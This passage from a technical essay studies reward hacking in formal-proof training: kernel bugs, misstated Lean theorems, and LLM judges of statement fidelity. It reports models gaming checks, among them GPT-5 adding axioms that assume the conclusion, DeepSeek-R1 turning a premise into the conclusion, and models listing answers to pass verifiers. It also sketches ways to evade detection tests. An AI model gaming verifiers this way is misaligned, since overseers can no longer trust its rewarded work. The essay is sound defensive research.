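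Lean doesn't yet have an equivalent. Carneiro and others are working towards one with lean4lean, but their proof doesn't yet cover inductive types. Lean4lean's unverified code for those types contained the Collatz bug, which supports the case for verification more than it counts against it.

Even a finished proof about lean4lean's logic wouldn't by itself exclude the counter overflow or a bug in the arithmetic library, because lean4lean is a Lean program and runs on Lean's runtime. Nanoda avoided the overflow because it doesn't use that runtime. A harness that ran both a verified lean4lean and nanoda would have one checker with proven logic and another that doesn't depend on Lean's runtime.

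Developers could move training to Candle today, but they would lose Lean's mathlib, most of the recent benchmarks and the large body of Lean proofs that language models have learned from. While the verification work continues, the practical choice for most developers is to keep Lean, export each accepted proof and check it with current versions of several kernels.

### Whether a false proof would survive expert review

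If all these checks failed, people might still notice a flawed proof. Max and Thomas have bet on whether they would, and Max wins if a flawed AI-generated proof passes Comparator and fools experienced Lean programmers for 48 hours.

Max, whose background is in cybersecurity as well as formal methods, thinks creative attackers regularly defeat assumptions that defenders didn't know they were making. His example is Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. A program could follow every rule of its language and still use Rowhammer to corrupt the checker's memory. He also expects the money now going into formal proof to put models under much stronger pressure to cheat.

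Thomas doubts that an exploit could stay hidden. His strongest argument is that any attack on the kernel that passes Comparator has to appear in the exported file as plain data, which can't run code on the reader's machine. Experts can safely load the file and examine each definition in as many ways as they like, and the attacker won't know in advance which tests they will use. A text search will also often find the functions needed to send the kernel a strange definition, because they are distinctive.

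Thomas's argument is weaker for very long proofs. He worries about a small exploit inside an enormous amount of code, and models can now write millions of lines. A text search still works at that scale, but an expert can't look closely at everything it finds. If the exploit depended on several harmless-looking parts in different files, no single line might look suspicious.

The Collatz proof is weak evidence for either side of the bet. Three days passed between its publication and Gopinathan's report, but the bet is about how long a flaw survives expert attention, and Max concedes that anyone who reviewed this proof, including Claude, could tell that it was cheating. A disproof of a famous conjecture also invites much more suspicion than a false proof of something most mathematicians already believe would.

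Thomas seems more likely to win if the proof relies on a kernel bug, because experts can keep testing a finite file until they find a failure. But Max can also win under the terms with a subtly wrong statement, and Thomas admits that his analysis barely covers that possibility. Every kernel would then be right to accept the proof, and inspecting the kernel's input would reveal no malformed expression. A win for Max might therefore be no evidence about whether kernels are sound.

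### Bugs that models found on request and bugs learned from reward

Cases from 2026 show that AI systems can find kernel bugs when people ask them to. Stérin asked Claude to look for proofs of False, Hulin worked with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Selsam used OpenAI's internal models for what Lean's developers call adversarial testing. In each case, the model was looking for bugs because its user wanted it to.

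In a case of reward hacking, by contrast, a model asked to prove an ordinary theorem would happen on a kernel bug, and training would make it more likely to use the bug again. No public account of these bugs describes such a case. The LongCat and DeepSeek models did produce false proofs during or after training, but these proofs got past the harness or the elaborator without Lean's kernel having to accept an invalid derivation.

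Max points out that outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI found all the bugs deliberately or discovered some when a model cheated in training. The phrase "adversarial testing" and the fact that an agent went on to write two exploits for one bug both suggest a deliberate search, but the first hint could still have come from a training run. Companies seldom publish the proofs their models write in training, so the lack of a documented case of such cheating is only modest evidence that it hasn't happened.

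A model that is trying to prove a theorem might rarely exploit a kernel bug, because it will usually write tactics, which Lean's elaborator processes before anything reaches the kernel. Exploiting most of the summer's bugs required a program that bypassed the elaborator. A model asked to break the kernel can spend all its effort looking for such bugs by reading source code and testing strange definitions. A harness can make the elaborator harder to bypass by refusing submissions that define new commands or run their own programs, but it then rejects some useful proofs and relies on a filter that may have gaps.

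The barrier weakens as models get better at research and as training tasks let them use a command line, inspect files and work for hours. A capable model might try to exploit the kernel after everything else had failed.

AI companies that kept exported copies of the proofs they rewarded before the summer could recheck them with Lean 4.34.0 or later and a current version of nanoda to look for past cases. Some proofs would be rejected for harmless reasons, such as the new limit on the size of numbers. But if a proof passed the old kernel and failed the new one because of a soundness fix, the company could trace when it first appeared in training and whether similar proofs became more common afterwards.

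## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Even a perfect kernel accepts a correct proof of a misstated theorem. Statement fidelity is how closely a formal statement matches what someone intended, and the fourth premise is that the rewarded statements have this fidelity. Meituan's model caused a separate problem by changing notation, which altered a theorem that had already been assigned.

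### Four kinds of bad statement

A formal statement can differ from the intended claim because it omits a condition. In a competition problem from 1991, the task is to show that the pairs among any 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the first version in CombiBench didn't require the points to be distinct. All 997 could then be the same point, which gives only one midpoint, so the formal statement was false.

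A weaker statement follows from the intended one but leaves part of it out. A 1983 olympiad problem asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and then asks when equality occurs. Widely used versions of miniF2F include only the inequality.

A vacuous statement is true only because its assumptions can never all hold. If a theorem about a number n assumes both n < 3 and n > 5, Lean will accept a proof that n is prime, or that n equals a million. Real cases are harder to spot. One CombiBench problem concerned an infinite word whose shortest repeating block has N letters. The formal version assumed that shifting the word by any number of places smaller than N would change it. But zero is smaller than N, and shifting by zero places changes nothing, so no word could meet the assumption.

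A definition mismatch occurs when the library's version of a concept differs from ordinary usage. Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 2 − 3 = 0. A problem in FormalMATH, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The task is to prove that N contains everything in M and more besides. The formal version uses natural numbers, which changes N:

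| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| b² − 4b + 5 in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

M contains 2 and Lean's N doesn't, so the formal statement is false even though it looks just like the original problem.

Lean also defines division by zero as zero, which can make a problem too easy. For example, the equation 1/x = 0 has no real solution in ordinary mathematics, but in Lean x = 0 is a solution.

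A weak or vacuous formal statement is worse for training than a false one, because the model can be rewarded without proving what was meant. The model can't prove a false statement, so it gets no reward and only wastes computing time.

### How common bad statements are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 10,318 statements from the 13 dataset versions in their audit. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, but most were warnings, such as a division whose denominator the checker couldn't prove to be non-zero. Only 398 had a machine-checked certificate of a defect, and half of those were the axioms in ProverBench. The remaining 199 are about one per 52 statements. These figures aren't error rates, because many of the dataset versions are copies of the same problems and the checkers can't detect a true, provable statement that differs in meaning from its source.

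People who compare statements with their sources find far more defects than automatic checkers do. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) tested ways of checking fidelity on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, using another team's audit as the answer key. That audit had labelled 204 of 367 statements incorrect, whereas the automatic checkers certified only 5 defects in the copy of ProofNet that Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined. Reviewers working with Mei and Douglas also found 205 defects among 617 statements from research-level Lean projects. In 184 cases the Lean differed from the text, and in 21 the text was faulty. Such counts depend on how strictly a reviewer reads, but a clean result from an automatic checker is weak evidence that a statement matches its source.

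*ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, audits published proofs with four checks: listing each proof's axioms, searching for banned tactics, looking for counterexamples through the statement's negation, and scoring how closely the statement matches the original problem. The axiom check was applied to 635 miniF2F proofs, 438 by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 by Kimina-Prover. Under the strictest list of axioms, all passed except 11 Kimina proofs that used `native_decide`, the same number that SafeVerify had rejected. A third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, couldn't be audited this way because its released miniF2F "proofs" were only problem statements followed by `sorry`.

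The matching score marked 15.2% of DeepSeek's test items as misaligned. This is weaker evidence than the axiom check, because the score comes from a model that measures how similar two texts are, and a faithful statement can look unlike its source. The figure is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate from expert annotation, but the two methods could be flagging different problems. The axiom check found no faulty DeepSeek proof, whereas Ammanamanchi and colleagues count one in miniF2F that relied on the `apply?` bug. Either that proof was not in the audited files or the audit missed it.

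Defects in formal statements can lower a model's score as well as raise it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 statements with proven defects and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were unprovable, but one solved 3 of the repaired statements and the other solved 2. Repairing weakened statements in ProofNet instead reduced pass rates.

Weak statements, like exploits, distort the reward most on problems that a model can rarely solve. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements are easy because they were misstated, and a model proves all 50 of them and 19 (2%) of the other 950. Then 50 of its 69 rewarded theorems, or 72%, are misstated. If the model could prove 80% of the others, the share would be 6%. Harmonic's Aristotle resolved Erdős Problem 124 by proving a weaker statement than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until Aristotle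 found a trivial proof.

### Why no proof can establish fidelity

Lean cannot check fidelity, the match between a formal statement and what a person meant, because it can compare only formal objects. Someone could write a second formal statement, B, that they trust more than the assigned statement, A, and prove in Lean that the two are equivalent. A is then right if B is right, but someone still has to check that B says what was meant. Proving B equivalent to a third formal statement would leave that statement to be checked in the same way.

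Logical equivalence is also a weak test of whether two statements mean the same thing. Once Lean has proofs of two theorems, it can prove them equivalent even if they are unrelated, so Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2. A useful comparison has to restrict the proof, for example to unfolding definitions and matching the assumptions one by one. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues introduced an automatic measure called BEq+ in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*. It compares a new statement with a reference by trying to prove each from the other. BEq+ correlates strongly with human judgement, so it is valuable for comparing translation programs. It is less help in choosing statements for training, because a developer who already had a trusted reference could assign that instead.

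Proofs can still provide evidence about whether a formal statement says what was meant, though mostly by showing that it doesn't. If the intended claim is true and Lean proves the formal version false, the two must differ. If a definition of "prime" lets Lean prove that 4 is prime, the definition is wrong. Proofs that 2, 3 and 5 are prime and that 4 isn't make the definition more credible, but like unit tests, they can miss an error in a case that nobody tried.

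### Who controls the statement

When people write the statements before training, training can't add mistakes to them. A model may find a mistake that is already there, as Aristotle did, but exploiting it earns reward only on that one problem, and correcting the statement removes that reward permanently. The people who wrote the statements also had no reason to make them easy, so many of their errors will make a statement unprovable rather than easier to prove. This is the safest arrangement, but experts write formal statements slowly, and a training run may need many thousands of them. Developers therefore turn to autoformalization, in which a model translates ordinary mathematical text into formal statements.

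A separate model that only writes statements isn't rewarded for weak ones unless its developers select for them, which they can do by accident. Mohammad (2026) observes that developers mostly accept an automatic translation if it compiles and, in some cases, if a prover can then prove it. Translations that are too weak are the most likely to pass that second test.

The pipeline in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* selects statements in a similar way. The team's translator writes several formal versions of a problem, and a second model discards those that seem to change its meaning. The prover then attempts different versions in turn, and the team keeps the proofs that pass. They did this to make a correct proof more likely, and it probably does. But if one version in four is too weak and slips past the filter, it is also the most likely to be proved and enter the training data, even if the translator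 is never rewarded for weak statements.

The incentive to change the statement is strongest when the rewarded model writes both the statement and the proof. The model could earn full reward by proving 1 = 1, unless something compares its theorem with the original problem. In *LeanFlow* (2026), a system that translates whole papers into Lean, a reviewer model with a fresh context compares the Lean statement with the source and can reject the statement or ask for a new draft. The prover starts only after the reviewer approves the statement, so it can't go back and weaken its target when it gets stuck. In training, though, the model would then have an incentive to get weaker statements past the reviewer, because they would be easier to prove.

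### What GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 did with the freedom to translate

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models exploit this freedom. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems in English, 203 from the FOLIO dataset and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each problem consists of some premises and a conclusion that may or may not follow from them. The model had to write the premises as Lean axioms, state the conclusion as a theorem, and then prove the theorem, prove its negation, or answer that it could prove neither. No library fixed the vocabulary, so the model had to invent its own predicates, which left a lot of room to mistranslate.

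In the main experiment, one model did everything in a single pass, under three sets of instructions:

- In baseline runs, the model chose its own answer.
- In directed runs, the instructions told it to prove that the conclusion was true or, in a separate run, that it was false. It could report failure.
- In nudged runs, the instructions added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and they no longer included an example of a model reporting failure.

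The paired runs make some cheating visible, because a faithful translation can support a proof in at most one direction.

Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled, depending on the model and the instructions. In the directed and nudged runs, the models reported failure 40% to 76% of the time, although they could have produced a proof by assuming whatever it needed. Kim and colleagues also had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, classify 124 wrong answers that came with compiled proofs, and it judged 95 of the translations faithful. They conclude that there was no evidence of systematic gaming. The hint may have had some effect, since 17 of 49 wrong answers in the nudged runs had unfaithful translations, compared with 12 of 75 in the other runs.

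Splitting the work into two stages produced more trouble. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem. A later call to the same model received that text, with instructions not to change it, and had to supply the proof. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts. Of the 105 additions the team analysed, 59 assumed the conclusion. GPT-5 tended to do this after its first proof attempts had failed. A program that compared the output of the two stages found these additions easily, much as Comparator would find a changed statement.

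DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered the fixed text, and its errors came earlier, in the translation. One problem had the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A careful proof needs a rule linking Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as the conclusion, after noting in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The two stages then matched, and the judge model also missed the error. An answer key couldn't have exposed it either, because the final answer was correct. On the same problem, GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully and added the conclusion as an axiom when it got stuck, but still answered "Uncertain".

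This is good evidence against assuming that a model always exploits the gap between a valid proof and a faithful translation. It is weaker evidence about training, because Kim and colleagues only prompted the models, and neither earned a reward for a compiled proof. Both models also date from 2025. The classification relied on a judge that could miss the errors in question, and only 29 of the wrong answers counted as unfaithful. In the *Re:Form* experiment, training did reward specifications for passing a verifier, and the model learned to write weak ones.

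### When a language model judges fidelity

Developers who automatically translate problems into formal statements usually ask a language model whether each statement matches its source. This brings back the learned judge that formal proof was supposed to replace. The judge's task is now easier, because it compares two short texts instead of following a proof, but a model in training can still learn which errors the judge misses.

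Mei and Douglas measured how often judges accept bad statements. They compared single language models with their own method, which combines two kinds of language-model review with mechanical tests. The table covers ProofNet and a set of formulas they built from a reference work on mathematical functions, partly by deliberately inserting errors.

| Method | Bad formulas accepted | Good formulas rejected | Bad ProofNet statements accepted | Good ProofNet statements rejected |
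|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 of 289 | 12.1% | 44 of 204 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 of 289 | 17.6% | 26 of 204 | 8.0% |
| Combined method | 5 of 289 | 45.1% | 14 of 204 | 14.7% |

The ProofNet columns show the fairer test, because Mei and Douglas developed their method while working on the formulas. On ProofNet, GPT-5.5 accepted about one in eight bad statements, and the combined method accepted about one in fifteen.

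A filter's error rate on a single statement understates the risk when the translator can keep trying, as in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, where it can revise a statement until the filter accepts it. Suppose a filter accepts one in eight bad statements and its errors are independent. A translator that submits ten different bad versions of a problem then has a 74% chance (1 − (7/8)¹⁰) of getting at least one accepted. Real errors aren't independent, because a filter that catches a mistake once will often catch it again, so the actual chance is probably lower.

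A translator could sometimes get a rejected statement accepted by resubmitting it unchanged. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined ten pairs of translations in which GPT-5.2 had accepted one and rejected the other. Lean proved the two statements equivalent in nine of the pairs. One pair was identical word for word, and GPT-5.2 had scored one copy 10 and the other 2. These pairs were chosen for their disagreement, so they don't show how often GPT-5.2's verdicts are inconsistent.

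The share of accepted statements that are faithful also depends on what the translator submits. For *FaithSieve* (2026), a system for grading mathematical proofs, two experts reviewed 135 statements that its learned gate had already judged. The gate had accepted 105 of the 115 faithful statements and 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones. Because most of the statements were faithful, 89% of the accepted ones were too. If training made half of the translator's statements unfaithful and the gate's error rates stayed the same, 42% of the accepted statements would be unfaithful. Six of the 13 unfaithful statements the gate accepted were vacuous or trivial, the easiest kind for a model to prove.

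### Testing a statement before and after the proof

A prover can try to prove the negation of a statement. If it succeeds, the statement is false, and either the translation or the source contains a mistake. Mei and Douglas use a similar test that takes less computation, in which a program evaluates a claim at sample points. In the dataset from *Beyond Compilation*, it flagged 41 statements that had been labeled "correct", and expert review found defects in all of them. One gave an error bound for the Taylor series of a function. For f(z) = eᶻ, the bound would require a single constant C with |z| ≤ C|z|² for every small z. No such constant exists, because C would have to be at least 1/|z|, which grows without limit as z approaches 0. The Lean version was a faithful translation of a false claim, and every language-model judge in the comparison had accepted it.

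This test is useful for cleaning benchmarks but does little to prevent reward hacking. It finds false statements, which a model can't prove anyway, and misses weak or vacuous ones because they are true. It is more useful against reward hacking when a task also rewards disproofs, because a careless translation can turn an open conjecture into a false statement with an easy counterexample.

Contradictory assumptions are a more dangerous error. To find them, Mei and Douglas take a finished proof, replace the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary placeholder, and compile it again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. This test caught a faulty statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics. The source lists the zeros in one quarter of the complex plane by their distance from the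 origin. The Lean version assumed that the same zeros could be listed by increasing real part. No such list can exist, because some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so there is no smallest one to put first. The proof compiled, and every other method in the comparison accepted the statement.

The test suits training because it runs on proofs that have already passed, but a model could learn to evade it. A proof that slightly rearranges the conclusion before using the contradiction in the assumptions won't compile with the placeholder, so the test won't flag it. A more robust test is to have a prover try to derive False from the assumptions alone, though a failed search doesn't show that they are consistent. An example that satisfies all the assumptions does show this, and Lean can check it. This takes seconds for the simplest theorems, but finding an example for an advanced one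 may be a research problem.

Correct statements also sometimes have contradictory assumptions on purpose. Fermat's Last Theorem says that four conditions on whole numbers can't all hold together, so a natural Lean version lists them as assumptions and concludes False. An automatic test for contradictory assumptions would flag this version, and someone who knows what the theorem is meant to say would have to dismiss the warning.

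Translating the formal statement back into English gives a reader or judge something easier to compare with the source. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, uses a careful version of this test. One model translates the Lean into English without seeing the original problem, so it can't fill gaps from the source. One panel then compares the English with the problem without seeing the Lean, while another reads the Lean and looks for vacuous assumptions and trivial solutions. Each panel has three GPT-5.5 and three Claude Opus 4.8 jurors, and a statement needs at least two votes from each model family on both panels. But if one family falls a single vote short, the benchmark reruns that family's jurors once and keeps the result with more votes in favour, which tilts the process towards acceptance. Back-translation also relies on learned judgement, and the faulty Fresnel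 statement passed a back-translation check.

Expert reading remains the best test, but experts make mistakes. Mei and Douglas's combined method accepted three statements labelled "incorrect" in the *Beyond Compilation* dataset, and after review they would relabel two of those as correct. The same review found defects in 61 statements labelled "correct". Language models can help experts decide where to look. In a test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues on 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right, so an expert would dismiss about three false alarms for each real error. In a training run, it would make sense to start with theorems whose proofs are surprisingly short for their difficulty, since a trivial proof exposed the mistake in Erdős Problem 124.

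Developers could also reward the model for reporting bad statements. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for verified software, similarly accepts machine-checked evidence that a specification is defective. Developers might reward a proof that a theorem's assumptions contradict each other at least as highly as a proof of the theorem. The kernel could check the proof of contradiction, and the model would gain nothing by using the contradiction to prove the theorem instead. The kernel could not confirm a report that a statement is merely too weak, because that depends on what the statement's author meant.

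## Specifications for programs and the software beneath them

Someone who formalises a famous theorem can compare the Lean version with a sentence that mathematicians have used for decades, but most programs have no such sentence. People describe the program they want with a name, a few examples and many shared assumptions, and whoever writes the specification has to turn these into formal clauses, often for the first time. If they leave out a requirement that matters, a verified program can still violate that requirement.

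### What a sorting function has to guarantee

Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing a sorting function and proving that it meets this specification:

For every list l of numbers, no item in sort(l) is smaller than the item before it.

If a sorting specification requires only that the output be in order, a function that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets it, because an empty list has no items out of order. The proof is trivial, and the kernel correctly accepts it. Every real sorting function also satisfies the specification, so it isn't vacuous.

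The developer can rule out this solution by adding a second clause, that sort(l) is a rearrangement of l. For any list of numbers, only one output now satisfies both clauses. But the specification still allows very slow methods. A function can meet it by trying rearrangements of the list one by one until it finds one in order. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion rearrangements, so a computer that tried a billion per second could take 77 years. Another function might fill the machine's memory by storing all the rearrangements first.

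Adding a speed requirement to a specification is hard. In Lean, two functions that give the same output for every input are provably equal, so anything Lean can prove about a fast sorting function also holds for a slow one that gives the same outputs. To specify running time, the developer has to build a separate model of it, such as a version of the function that counts its comparisons. Someone then has to judge whether that count is a good guide to the time a real machine takes.

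*zk.golf* (Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen, 2026) describes a similar hole that the security company zkSecurity had to deal with in a contest to write efficient circuits. A circuit here is a set of equations that lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct. It is sound if nobody can use it to convince anyone of a false result, and complete if it works for every true one. If the contest required only soundness, the most efficient entry would be one equation that can never hold, such as 1 = 0. That circuit would be sound because nobody could use it to convince anyone of any result, true or false. The contest therefore requires proofs of both properties.

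Contestants also have to prove the size of their circuits, which is feasible because size is a count of variables and equations. Paradigm, an investment firm, runs a contest whose objective is harder to define mathematically. Contestants rewrite a compiler for Solidity, a language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain, to reduce the fees that the compiled programs incur. According to Paradigm's *How it works*, contestants prove a fixed Lean theorem to show that their compiler is correct, while the organisers measure the fees by running a private set of programs. The organisers publish only the total so that contestants can't tailor the compiler to individual tests. Proof replaces tests for correctness, but they still have to guard against people gaming the fee tests.

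### Models that listed the answers

A check can also fail to test the main purpose of a task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual check accepts a rule if it gives the right label for every train in the puzzle.

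Some models listed the eastbound trains by name. These lists pass the check but contain no rule that could apply to a new train. GPT-5 disguised one as a rule, under which a train was eastbound if it had any of several cars identified by name.

To find these shortcuts, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars, left their colours and other attributes unchanged, and checked the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. They tested each model on 1,000 puzzles, and the table shows some of the models' results on the hardest 250. The last column is the sum of the general rules and the shortcuts.

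| Model | Found a general rule | Used a shortcut | Would pass the usual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0% | 2% |

The usual check would have ranked GPT-5 nano first, although the model almost never found a rule. GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts as its reasoning effort increased, from none in all 1,000 puzzles at low effort to 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. At higher effort, it also found general rules more often.

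Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because only models trained that way used them. Three things weaken this comparison: they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, GPT-5 nano produced nearly three-quarters of the shortcuts, and two of the three Olmo models trained this way produced none.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the usual check and the other with the check with new names. In the first run, the scores under the two checks rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By the end, the model scored about 3.5 points higher, out of 10, under the usual check than under the check with new names. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment used only one small model, but the reward was the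 only difference between the runs, so it is good evidence that the model learned the shortcut from the weaker check.

A proof assistant wouldn't have prevented this, because Lean could verify a proof that the list gives every train in the puzzle the right label. The task was meant to find a pattern that also applies to other trains, but the check, which worked as written, didn't require one.

Renaming doesn't block every shortcut either. A model could describe each eastbound train by the colour and shape of every car, and join the descriptions with "or". If no westbound train fitted any of the descriptions, this answer would still pass after any renaming. The developers could block it by limiting the length of the rule, but only if they anticipated the problem.

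### The verified zlib

Omissions in a specification become more serious when attackers can choose a program's input. By April 2026, ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems covers every piece of data d smaller than a gigabyte and every compression level k:

decompress(compress(d, k)) = d

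A "compressor" and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy the equation. The equation also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, but an attacker can send a file that no correct compressor would produce. Other proofs in the project cover the compression format and its checksum.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to look for crashes. The writer gave the job to an agent based on Claude, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. Over about 19 hours, the agent's 16 fuzzers completed 105,823,818 runs. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but found two other faults.

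One fault was in the archive parser, the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP files. A ZIP file lists the size of each item inside it, and the parser requested that much memory without checking the listed size against the real size of the file. A 156-byte file that listed several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of contents could therefore crash the program. An attacker could use such a file to stop a system from working (a denial of service).

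This fault belongs to the specification, because nobody had stated or proved any theorem about the parser. An obvious theorem, that the parser extracts the right contents from every valid archive, wouldn't have been enough because, like the sorting specification, it places no limit on memory. The specification would also have had to require the parser to reject any size the file can't support.

The other fault is in the trusted computing base. Lean's runtime reserves memory for a compiled program's arrays, adding 24 bytes to each to store information about the array. If a program asks for an array close to the largest size a 64-bit number can express, the sum wraps round to a small number. The runtime then reserves only about 23 bytes, and the program may write far more data than that, overwriting adjacent memory. This is a buffer overflow, which attackers can sometimes use to take control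 of a program. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

No theorem about lean-zip's definitions could have revealed the overflow, because an array in Lean's logic is a sequence of values, with no location in memory that a neighbouring array could overwrite. The machine runs compiled code, and the proofs apply to that code only if the compiler and runtime behave as the definitions require.

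A better specification would still have protected lean-zip, because both faults could start from the same unchecked size in a ZIP file. A parser proved to reject impossible sizes would never have passed one to the runtime. Other Lean programs would have remained exposed to the runtime fault until the developers fixed it.

The fuzzing result is encouraging, but the proofs don't fully explain it. Lean prevents many memory errors even in unverified programs, and the experiment didn't test an unverified Lean version for comparison. Fuzzers that look for crashes can also miss wrong answers. The post compares the result with the 2011 CSmith project, which found no bugs in the verified optimisation passes of the C compiler CompCert but found some in its unverified front end.

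If a developer trained a model to write software like lean-zip and rewarded only the proofs, lean-zip would earn full reward despite both faults. Training would then not reward the model for making the parser safe. It could even favour programs that put difficult work into modules the theorems don't cover, because those programs are easier to verify.

Partial verification has also left gaps in commercial systems. In June 2026 the company Axiom reported a flaw in the software that produces cryptographic proofs for Starknet, a blockchain network. Engineers had verified some of the software's circuits in Lean. Axiom's automated auditor still forged a proof of an invalid calculation, and the unmodified verifiers accepted it. According to Axiom, only someone who controlled the authorised prover could have exploited the flaw.

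### Checking the model of the software

Lean-zip is written in Lean, so theorems can be stated directly about the program. For a program in another language, someone first has to describe in Lean what programs in that language do. Every later proof depends on that description.

People can test a formal description of a programming language if a computer can run it. Paradigm's *About the Spec Hunt Challenge* describes a contest based on solidity-lean, a Lean model of Solidity that computes what a program returns and stores. Contestants look for programs on which the model and the real system give different results. The organisers' harness runs each program on both and compares the results, so nobody has to trust a contestant's report. Each confirmed difference is a bug in the formal model, which a reviewing agent then fixes.

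The contest is a good way to find mistakes, but like other testing, it can't show that none remain. The organisers also exclude some features, including fees and sections of low-level code, so the contest can't reveal errors there.

Other assumptions about the software can enter a proof as axioms. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed a published Lean verification of SP1, a virtual machine, and found four axioms declared in the code. One fixes a platform setting by assuming that a particular interface is off. A harness with a strict axiom list would reject any proof that used this axiom, even if the assumption were true of the real machine. If the harness made an exception, someone would have to check whether the axiom is true of the machine.

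### The case for proofs in coding benchmarks

Even an incomplete specification can be a better target than a set of tests. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that coding benchmarks should require proofs as well as tests. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests, since (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. When researchers expanded the tests for the benchmark HumanEval, about a third of the solutions that had passed before no longer did. Better tests therefore help, but only a proof covers every possible input.

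Amrollahi and colleagues also examined six bugs from real projects in SWE-Bench. Each project's tests had accepted the faulty code. For each bug, they wrote a Lean specification that the repaired code satisfies and the faulty code doesn't. The median specification was 28 lines long. They chose these six from about twenty attempts, so the results show that short specifications can catch real bugs, but not how often they do.

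One of the six has the same weakness as the first sorting specification. It concerns a filter that should accept only derangements, which are rearrangements where no item stays in its original place. The specification requires everything the filter accepts to be a derangement, so a filter that rejected everything would satisfy it. Amrollahi and colleagues point this out. They wanted only to separate the faulty code from the repair, and this requirement was enough for that. A developer who used the specification as a reward would also need to require the filter to accept every derangement.

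To see how far current methods go, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 to write programs for specifications from two benchmarks, Verina and an early edition of VeriBench. If a program passed the tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, up to 50 to prove it wrong.

| Outcome | Opus 4.6 on Verina | GPT-5.1 on Verina | Opus 4.6 on VeriBench | GPT-5.1 on VeriBench |
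|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 15% | 19% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Proved wrong | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Passed the tests, with no proof either way | 60% | 53% | 39% | 28% |
| Failed the tests | 5% | 4% | 40% | 34% |
| Failed before testing | 20% | 24% | 21% | 37% |

The models never proved a program wrong after it had passed the tests, and Amrollahi and colleagues concede that most of the unproved programs are probably correct. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these two models, now several releases old, struggled to write proofs than that the tests let incorrect programs through. It also suggests that rewarding only proofs in training would withhold credit from many correct programs.

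Amrollahi and colleagues accept that models might game proofs too. They argue that this would require either a kernel bug, which they call rare, or a specification that fails to capture what people want, and they consider only the second a serious threat. The eight soundness fixes of summer 2026 make kernel bugs harder to dismiss. They address the second problem by having experts review each specification once, when the benchmark is built. They think this is easier than reviewing tests, because a specification states the intended property directly, while tests only give examples from which a reader has to infer it. This argument is convincing for a 28-line specification of one function, but less so for the specification of a whole operating system.

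### When the model writes the specification

Models can do quite well when someone else supplies the specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write programs that provably met them. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Each language had a different number of problems, so these rates aren't a direct ranking of the languages.

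A benchmark that has the model write the specification needs a way to grade it. *Verina* (2025), which has 189 tasks, scores the code, specification and proof separately. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter standard to its 161 problems. The model's specification must match a reference hidden from the model, and its program must provably satisfy that specification. According to a 2026 account, models had fully solved one of these problems.

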